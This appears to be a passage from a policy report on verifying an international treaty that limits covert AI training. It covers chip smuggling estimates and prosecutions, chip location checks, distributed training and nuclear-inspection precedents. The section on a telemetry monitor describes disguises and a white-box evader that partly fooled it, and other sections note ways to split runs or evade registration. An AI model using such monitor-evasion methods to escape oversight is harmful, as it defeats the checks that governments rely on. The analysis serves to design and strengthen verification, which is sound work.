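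Tracking does little to find chips that companies have already sold, so starting early is valuable. If annual production kept tripling, the most recent year's chips would make up about two-thirds of all those ever made, or half if production doubled each year. A register that began only a year before an agreement took effect could therefore cover most of the computing power then in existence, leaving inspectors much less to search for.

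Inspectors would still need to search for older chips and check that officials were not falsifying the register. They could use a shortfall in the records to work out how much computing to look for, and if they found an undeclared site, they would know that the records were wrong.

### What intelligence agencies might add

Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites than researchers using public information can. They have spies and intercepted messages, and may have better satellite images than anyone can buy. Scher and Thiergart note that methods for detecting underground construction are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that agencies may have capabilities missing from their analysis, and that public information reveals little about what agencies could achieve by combining their capabilities.

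But the agencies would also have a harder task, because they would be looking for data centers hidden by a government that expected to be watched, while Epoch and Clymer looked for ones that companies were mostly not trying to hide. So 10,000 H100-equivalents could be too high or too low an estimate of what agencies could find in practice.

Outsiders do not know how well the American government has counted China's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives its own estimate and expresses hope that the government "secretly maintains a credible estimate". If an agency did find a hidden site, it might not want to explain how, because the violator could learn to defeat the method. The other members of an agreement would then have to decide whether to act on evidence they could not fully examine.

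## What AI chip smuggling shows

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and smugglers have tried to get them in. This is the closest existing case to enforcing a limit on covert AI development, because a treaty's inspectors would have to track the same chips. But the American controls restrict who can have the chips, not how much computing the owner may use to train a model.

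### The controls and the agency behind them

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened a rule it had issued on October 7, 2022. Exporters need a license to send China advanced AI chips or computers that contain them. Since November 2023, they have also needed one to sell to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. The bureau repeated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

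The bureau is small for this job. In the 2024 fiscal year it had about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff for all its export controls, of which the chip rules are only one part. One smuggling case that prosecutors brought in 2026 involved servers worth 13 times that budget. The bureau's agents also depend on local authorities when they inspect buyers abroad. Gregory Allen told a House committee that China was betting its smugglers could find gaps in the bureau's enforcement.

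### Estimates of the smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, guessed in 2023 that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would be smuggled into China that year (CNAS, 2023). CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI has since compared its own estimates with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

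| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

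The medians are fairly close, but ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists can find sellers because many of them advertise. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Sales per seller are much harder to establish. Epoch's version allows for 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures gives about 8,000 chips, and the high ones give 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show why the published ranges are so wide.

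Epoch also estimated smuggling from the supply side, starting with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers have diverted. These total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for roughly 90% of them. Epoch then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of diversion is discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because studies suggest detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. This method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch combined with the 700,000 from its count of sellers to reach its estimate of 660,000.

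If all the allegations are true, the known cases cover about 43% of Epoch's median estimate of total smuggling, nearly all of its lowest estimate and 18% of its highest. Treating any of these figures as a measured detection rate would be circular, because Epoch had to assume a detection rate to calculate the total.

Trade statistics can help detect chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons. China has little reason to falsify its import records, because selling the restricted chips is legal there, but a government breaking a treaty would have a strong reason to hide such imports.

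### What the smuggled chips could train

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of China's AI total and 3% of the world's. That is roughly as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. At the top of Epoch's range, smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's total. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which the rules have generally allowed.

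At the speeds assumed earlier, 660,000 H100-equivalents working together could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about two and a half weeks. They could perform as much computation as xAI used to train Grok 4, an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about nine days.

But no single project has all these chips. One seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. If those 2,000 were H100s, they would take about 16 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only six days to pass the MIRI draft's ceiling. Smuggling on the scale of ordinary commercial orders would therefore be enough to exceed that ceiling.

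### Three cases

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. When the manufacturer audited the buyer that August, the accused allegedly presented non-working replicas, and they later tried to pass a Commerce Department inspection the same way. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

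The Justice Department did not disclose what first raised suspicion. Epoch, which identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro, notes that the bureau had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public. The charges are unproven, and they are against three individuals, not the company.

If the allegations are true, they show how much can happen before enforcement catches up. At Epoch's conversion rate for this case, $510 million bought about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment became public ten months after those shipments. If one developer had assembled all the chips immediately, it could have performed about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then, three-quarters of the highest ceiling in the draft agreements. A treaty could not rely on a process as slow as a criminal prosecution, even if that process eventually exposed every large shipment.

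In a smaller case, the owner of a Houston company and the company itself pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Over about seven months from October 2024, the owner and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips under false shipping papers. More than $50 million to pay for the chips came from China by wire transfer. In the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash and charged two other businessmen. The department again did not disclose how investigators first learned of the scheme. Based on the plea deal, Epoch counts 1,776 chips from the case as having reached China.

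The third case, which has not led to American charges, involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in data centers. Investigators became suspicious of it in 2024 while monitoring possible chip diversions, according to a government statement described in the Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe* reports that investigators requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities the next month. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June.

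The main evidence against Megaspeed is a discrepancy in chip counts. According to press reports quoted by Epoch, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported in December that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China and that the Justice Department was still investigating.

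Journalists have exposed some diversions too. Bloomberg traced 22 servers that Dell had sold to Aperia, another cloud company in Singapore, to a site in Shanghai, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. The reporters used documents submitted to Chinese authorities and checked the serial numbers with a source. Dell had already stopped supplying Aperia over concerns about diversion, and Singapore had arrested Aperia's chief executive, who pleaded not guilty. The company denies wrongdoing.

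These cases partly support the argument that violators must stay hidden at every step. Sales records, chip counts and equipment at its final location all provided evidence. But suppliers can see a suspicious order without recognizing it. In one case Epoch cites, a Chinese customer's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

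### Location checks and new laws

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to work with the government.

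Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software can report where chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites in person. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. It has also not given a start date, according to Voltgrid News in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026).

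Voltgrid News also cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in Shanghai. Treaty inspectors would need more precision to tell a declared data center from a hidden one in the same city. They could still use location checks to learn that a chip had left the area or stopped responding, which would be a reason to send someone to look.

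Congress may soon make checks of this kind compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which members of the House introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed an annual defense bill every year for half a century.

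The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March and called its requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its decision to require the software makes Foster's account easier to believe.

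The act would let the Commerce Department choose the method and give it up to a year to impose one. Besides location signals, the committee's version allows "periodic" audits of the buyer's site. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this wording does not require surprise visits. The alleged deception in the server case suggests that auditors also need a reliable way to tell working chips from copies.

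Other proposals focus on people and shipping. The Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies.

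### A commercial rule and a treaty

Washington has not enforced its controls consistently. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, then lifted the restriction in July. In December it decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 does as many operations per second as an H100, so Washington was prepared to license up to about one and a half times as much computing power as Epoch thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. Nvidia later stopped these sales.

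Members of Congress have generally wanted stricter rules. In January 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for tighter licensing despite opposition from the White House's AI adviser, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Governments that signed a treaty because they feared for their survival would presumably be more consistent and spend far more than $191 million. The smuggling record is therefore better evidence of what happens under weak enforcement than of the best that governments could do.

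Smuggling also appears to respond to incentives. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during the roughly three months when the H20 was restricted, and gray-market demand seemed to fall after the restriction ended. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the controls make chips more expensive even when they fail to stop a shipment. That is a partial success for a policy meant to slow China down, but it would be worth much less under a treaty if a single project could be catastrophic and a government was willing to pay double.

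In some ways a smuggler has an easier job than a covert AI developer. Once the chips reach China, sellers can advertise them and companies can install them without breaking Chinese law. Under a treaty that China had signed, the buyer would have to hide the chips until the project ended. Inspectors could also enter declared data centers in China, where American export officers now have very little access.

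Investigators would lose some of those advantages against a covert project run by the Chinese government. The smugglers in the American cases were mostly businesspeople who had to deceive customs officers, suppliers and the police. A government could exempt its project from scrutiny by all three at home and buy chips from domestic factories. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, even without such protection.

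Past smuggling would also make a future treaty harder to verify. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is already higher than the MIRI researcher's top estimate of how many would escape monitoring after an agreement, which was 500,000. China could solve much of this problem by declaring the smuggled chips, perhaps in return for an amnesty for the companies that bought them. Other countries would have trouble checking the declaration, because the sales records for many of those chips end with a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia.

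## How the contest between violators and detectors changes over time

An agreement on AI might have to last for decades. In that time, violators would get better at hiding and inspectors better at searching, while the forbidden work would probably come to need fewer chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) staged a small version of this contest in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They built a monitor that detects whether a chip is training a model, then spent five rounds trying to fool it and repairing it afterwards.

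### Five rounds between a monitor and an evader

The monitor uses nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Software collects them once a second without slowing the chip down, and they reveal nothing about the contents of the model or its training data. A program then classifies the chip's work from about half a minute of readings.

Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs on 9 types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the H100 and newer data center chips. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single chip. The chips trained a model in 867 of the runs, and the researchers disguised the training in 421 of these. In the other 537 runs, the chips ran finished models, did scientific calculations, mined cryptocurrency, processed video or sat idle.

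In each round, the researchers invented disguises aimed at the monitor's weaknesses, then retrained the monitor on examples of them. They also left one family of disguises at a time out of the retraining and tested the monitor on that family, to see how well it handled unfamiliar disguises. In the fifth round, they let the evader study the monitor's inner workings.

| Round | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining | Unseen disguises detected after retraining |
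|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, evader knows the monitor | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

Each range runs from the disguises that worked best to those that worked worst. New disguises had some success in every round, and in the fifth the best of them escaped detection 94% of the time. Retraining then brought detection to 100%, but a real evader would not supply examples to retrain on. Inspectors would first have to catch a disguise or think of it themselves, so the last column better reflects what they would face. The final monitor detected an average of 95.2% of unseen disguises excluding the fifth round and 92.2% including it.

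Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the monitor from the inspectors, which a state with good spies might manage. The figures for this round are the least certain, since the 43% is an average over three variants of one disguise and the 87% over eight variants of another. Because there was only one such round, nobody knows whether the monitor would keep improving against an evader who could always look inside it.

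The paper concludes that defenders are "structurally favored", partly for a physical reason. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as only processing it, because the chip also has to work out how to adjust the model's parameters. An evader cannot eliminate the extra energy use without giving up the training. Work on groups of chips was harder to disguise than work on single chips, because the traffic between chips provides further signs. After learning from eight of the chip models, the monitor was at least 99% accurate on the ninth when nobody was disguising the work, so inspectors would not have to start over with a new generation of chips.

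These results depend on the assumption that the chip's owner cannot falsify the readings, swap them for others on their way to the inspectors, or replace the monitoring software. A government that owns the chips would have ample opportunity to try, and Rahman and Tajdari leave it to hardware engineers to build chips that could resist such tampering. They tested at most eight chips in a single machine, while frontier training uses thousands across many machines. They expect training on that scale to be just as distinctive, but they haven't shown it. The same researchers also acted as both evader and detector, and a government could assign far more people to evasion.

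False alarms would also be a problem. The monitor wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. In a declared data center with 10,000 chips, all doing legal work, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms at any moment. Inspectors could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more disguised training, or they could use a second method to check the flagged chips. One simple check is a power meter outside the computer. On a desktop machine, some disguised runs drew 180 to 230 watts more than the chip's own power reading, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work.

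### Keeping watch on declared chips

Telemetry only helps with chips that inspectors know about. For those chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to remain fairly effective as training becomes cheaper. Inspectors monitor each chip individually, so it makes little difference whether a forbidden run needs 100,000 chips or 1,000. Enforcement costs more because more actors could break the rules, but the method still works. This assumes that the dangerous work still needs specialized AI chips. Older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security, and it is unclear whether external sensors could cover all of them.

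Plan A's monitoring hardware would be cheap by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost of several billion dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

If an evader found a way to defeat the monitors, inspectors would still have stronger measures. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) suggests that states could give each other full access to the work their chips were doing. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. He therefore counts the defeat of monitoring as a reversible failure. But switching off the chips would become more disruptive as people came to depend on AI. A government that could turn off its data centers today with some complaints might find in ten years that hospitals and armies could not work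 without them.

A developer that rents chips could also divide one large training run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small job. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that the companies identify their customers and pool records of large jobs. A regulator could then add up jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. Seferis and Fist did not test the proposal on real customers. They think it would work because fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, and because a developer disguising a job can add activity to it but cannot reduce the computing that training needs. They say it would fail if developers could split a run into parts that exchange almost no data.

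### Training spread over many sites

Chips that train a model together normally have to exchange enormous amounts of data, which is why developers put them in one building. Researchers are finding ways to reduce this traffic. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut it about 500-fold, though the experiments used only four servers with eight chips each and models of at most a billion parameters. According to Barnett, frontier AI companies and smaller groups both continue to publish research on reducing it.

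If these methods worked at the frontier, a violator could train one model across many small sites that would each look harmless. The MIRI draft already prohibits this, since it treats chips networked to work together as a single cluster. But the owner of a small site could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a broader definition of the clusters that a state must register. The old definition covered clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. The new one also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The H200, a newer chip, is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so the new definition allows nine H200s at an unregistered site, down from 16.

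MIRI says that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. Technicians would visit each of these tens of thousands of sites to install and repair equipment. Some technicians might talk, and inspectors who found one site might be able to trace others.

The cost estimate, which MIRI released ahead of the full report, comes from a simulation that extends the results of published experiments to much larger networks. Even if it is right, a doubled cost would not deter a government that considered superintelligence worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, that would also cancel out the doubling in about seven and a half months. The larger number of sites probably helps detection more, because each additional site is another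 chance of exposure.

MIRI found this gap about five months after it published the draft, and could close it with a blog post. Under a treaty in force, the United States and China would have to agree on an amendment while one of them might be exploiting the gap. Barnett also lists measures to use if a memory limit is not enough, such as lowering the permitted size of unregistered clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but these would affect many more people who had done nothing wrong.

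### How fast the computing requirement falls

Each year, algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed for a given capability, and several estimates of this reduction are near the factor of three used so far. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares an estimate from Epoch AI that works out to about 2.8, one of about 3 that adjusts for falling hardware prices, and Dario Amodei's guess of about 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

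MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the computing needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. This estimate includes improvements in post-training, while the usual figure of 3 comes from data for 2012 to 2023 and concerns initial training. The higher figure may be inflated, because developers can tune later models to the tests that researchers use for the comparison. But it may also be more relevant to enforcement, since it measures how quickly a capability that once required a huge data center comes within reach of a smaller one.

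The evidence behind all these figures is thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates against models that reached a given capability with less computing than any before them. It fits a line to as few as three such models, so one unusual model could change the result considerably. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that different assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress probably comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. That would make inspectors' work harder, because a good training dataset is another file that a covert project could copy.

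*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower algorithmic progress under a treaty. It attributes 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more computing the larger the training run is. Part of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have resulted from developers using about four times as much computing every year. If a treaty stopped that growth, the computing needed to reach a given capability might fall much more slowly.

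Inspectors have much less time if the compute requirement falls by a factor of 60 each year than if it falls by a factor of 3. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 32,000 H100-equivalents for a year. Satellites become much less reliable below 10,000 H100-equivalents. The requirement would reach that level after about 13 months if it fell threefold each year, six months if it fell tenfold, and three and a half months if it fell sixtyfold. If it fell by a factor of only 1.3 each year, inspectors would have more than four years.

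### An example of hidden computing over time

A covert project's chips wear out over time, but the amount of computing it needs also falls. A simple example shows which effect is likely to be larger. Suppose a project has 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents and cannot obtain more. The chips work at 40% of their 16-bit speed, a slower rate than in the earlier tables, and deliver 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Each year, 10% of the remaining chips wear out. The forbidden result needs 10²⁸ FLOP at first. All of these numbers are assumptions.

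At the start, the project needs eight times as much computing as it can do in a year. Let *g* be the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After *t* years, a year of computing comes to 1.25 × 10²⁷ × 0.9ᵗ FLOP, and the requirement is 10²⁸/*g*ᵗ. A year's computing is therefore enough when

(0.9 × *g*)ᵗ ≥ 8.

The answer changes if the project can spread the work over many years, so the table shows that case too.

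| Yearly fall in the requirement | If one year's computing must be enough | If all computing since the start counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.3-fold | 13 years | 3.7 years |
| 1.1-fold | never | 6 years |

If the requirement falls threefold a year, the project succeeds in about two years under either assumption. If progress is slower, the outcome depends heavily on how long a single training run can usefully last. Seferis and Fist assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months. They would consider a violator effectively stopped if a run took three years or more, because the state of the art would have advanced by then. But if a treaty had halted progress everywhere else, a model that took six years to train could still be the most powerful in the world.

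The last column is somewhat too favorable to the violator because it counts computing from the first year as being as useful as computing from the final year, although the project would have done the early work with less efficient methods. The true values probably lie between the two columns.

Wear stops the project only if the chips wear out faster than the requirement falls. In the middle column, this happens when *g* is below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If a quarter of the chips wore out every year, a project with a 1.3-fold fall would never reach the requirement either. With a threefold fall, the heavier wear would only delay the project from 2.1 years to 2.6. Inspectors could not rely on hidden chips wearing out unless something had also slowed the research.

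### Better chips

More efficient chips make a hidden site harder to find. After an agreement takes effect, however, they help a covert project only if it can obtain them, and inspectors would be tracking them from the factory. Secret factories are unlikely to supply these chips soon. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the process is too complex and the plant too large. It would become more feasible if a dangerous model needed fewer or simpler chips, but they expect a secret factory to remain easier to find than the data center it supplied.

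The years before an agreement are the violator's best opportunity. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is already growing rapidly. He recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead, and require that new chips work only if they can prove their location. These measures would cost little now and would be useful even to a government that hasn't decided whether it wants a treaty.

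### AI as researcher and as inspector

AI systems could speed up the research that makes training cheaper. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence that AI companies are automating their own research. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about the same time. In a simple forecast by METR, AI performs more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

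So far there is little sign that automation is making AI improve faster overall. According to the think tank's report, Anthropic's own tests suggest an acceleration with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed none as of August 2026. Experiments may be holding research back, because they take a fixed amount of computing however quickly an AI system can think of them. If automation doubled the pace, a threefold yearly fall in the requirement would become ninefold, and the project in the example would need one year instead of two.

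Automated research would also leave inspectors with fewer people to watch. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. If a developer had already built a model that could do AI research, inspectors would have to look for very small clusters and check what people were using legal AI services for. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem, because training leaves many copies on different chips and nobody knows how to prove that none remain.

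Inspectors could also use AI, for instance to compare satellite images, customs records and electricity bills across an entire country. In the Plan A scenario, improved lie detectors and monitoring tools let both countries rule out covert projects by 2040. Those tools do not exist in a form that rival governments would trust. To develop them, the Institute for Progress proposes a consortium of government and industry, prize competitions and a data center built so that outsiders can verify what happens inside it. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor another country's computing without its consent.

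It is hard to say which side AI would help more. A covert project can use a discovery as soon as it makes one, whereas inspectors from rival countries must first agree that a new tool works and isn't a cover for spying. But inspectors would be able to run the best legal models on many declared chips, while a covert project would be limited to its hidden ones. Inspectors could also keep old telemetry, images and records and re-examine them with each improved tool, so a violator would have to worry about detection methods that did not exist when the project began.

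### Whether limits on research could slow the fall

Barnett argues that governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold back AI for more than a few months. He would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or easier to train across many sites, and leave other uses of AI alone. Enforcement would be difficult because researchers can emigrate. Governments may also keep foreigners out of classified programs, so even a government with no secret program would struggle to prove that it has none.

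There is no good estimate of how much such limits would achieve, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future work. A rough calculation is possible using the MIRI researcher's gut estimate that progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the best 500 researchers stopped. The requirement would then fall 1.44-fold a year (the cube root of 3) instead of threefold. If one year's computing has to be enough, the project in the example would need about eight years instead of two. If the requirement is really falling tenfold a year, the same slowdown would give inspectors only about three years.

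The extra time would help inspectors even if their methods did not improve. With a 1% chance of detection each month, they would find the project within two years about 21% of the time, and within eight years about 62% of the time. Research limits can be useful without stopping progress, but they would have to be extremely effective to protect the world from a patient violator. In the example, they would have to eliminate more than 90% of a threefold yearly rate of progress to keep the project from ever catching up.

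A cap on training might help slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, without any policing of researchers. If the gains that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes to two main innovations depend on growing computing budgets, and a treaty froze those budgets, a threefold yearly fall would shrink to about 1.14-fold. This is a crude extrapolation from the years up to 2023 and omits improvements in post-training, but it suggests that a slow fall is a realistic possibility under a strict cap.

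Research limits would work far better if they began before anyone discovered methods that make a small hidden cluster dangerous, because a discovery can't be undone. A covert project can also read whatever legal researchers publish. Plan A lets legal AI improve mainly through more chips rather than better algorithms, partly so that fewer useful discoveries reach covert projects. Under that plan, a covert project would also have to catch up with legal systems that keep improving. The MIRI draft would stop legal systems from improving, so a covert project could overtake them even if it progressed very slowly.

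## What nuclear inspections caught and missed

Inspectors have been checking for secret nuclear weapons work since the 1970s, so we have a long record of what states hid and how others found out. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that do not have nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA.

Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea all hid nuclear facilities while they were parties to the treaty, and only North Korea went on to build a bomb. Routine inspections missed the main secret facilities in all four countries, but they caught North Korea lying about its plutonium.

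### Iraq before 1991

Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor there in June 1981, Iraq began a secret program to enrich uranium, raising its share of the isotope uranium-235 until it could be used in a bomb. Some of this work went on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq also built a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

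American intelligence missed most of this too. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a 1983 CIA report that found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". The CIA thought Iraq could get a weapon by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier sold it a reactor fairly soon, but a country can enrich uranium without a reactor.

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons program for about ten years, and inspectors uncovered it because Iraq lost an unrelated war. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out, and the 1991 ceasefire terms let inspectors go almost anywhere. A defector told them about the enrichment equipment, and they photographed trucks carrying some of it away. Inspectors then dismantled the program. Miller judges that Iraq had probably been only a few years from a crude weapon. If it had stayed out of Kuwait, it might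 well have built a bomb before anyone stopped it.

The inspectors had done the job governments gave them, which was to check that declared material stayed where it should. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker finds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these inspections. Iraq at least planned to after invading Kuwait, when it started a crash program to extract uranium from its inspected reactor fuel, but the coalition's bombing ended the program.

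The US National Academies concluded in 2005 that IAEA-style inspections should detect any significant diversion from declared stocks, and treated secret production as a separate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten reached a similar conclusion about declared and hidden AI chips.

### How Iraq changed the rules

Governments responded to the failure in Iraq by giving inspectors more tools. In the 1990s the IAEA began to take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth and sending it to a laboratory. Enrichment plants shed particles too small to see, and the mix of isotopes in them shows how highly enriched the uranium is.

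In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement. States that accept it must also report their uranium mines, centrifuge factories, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on their nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit places like these at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country. If the state cannot let them in, it must try to satisfy them another way, such as by giving them access to a neighboring site.

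According to Baker, no state was known by 2023 to have built or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while the protocol applied to it. He also calls the protocol nearly untested at finding such plants. It may have deterred some governments, but those planning to cheat may also have avoided signing it.

The new methods can find old evidence. Using the protocol, inspectors took samples at three undeclared sites in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium. The agency later linked the sites to a program that had ended in the early 2000s. Detection more than 15 years later can show that a government lied, but it comes too late to stop the program.

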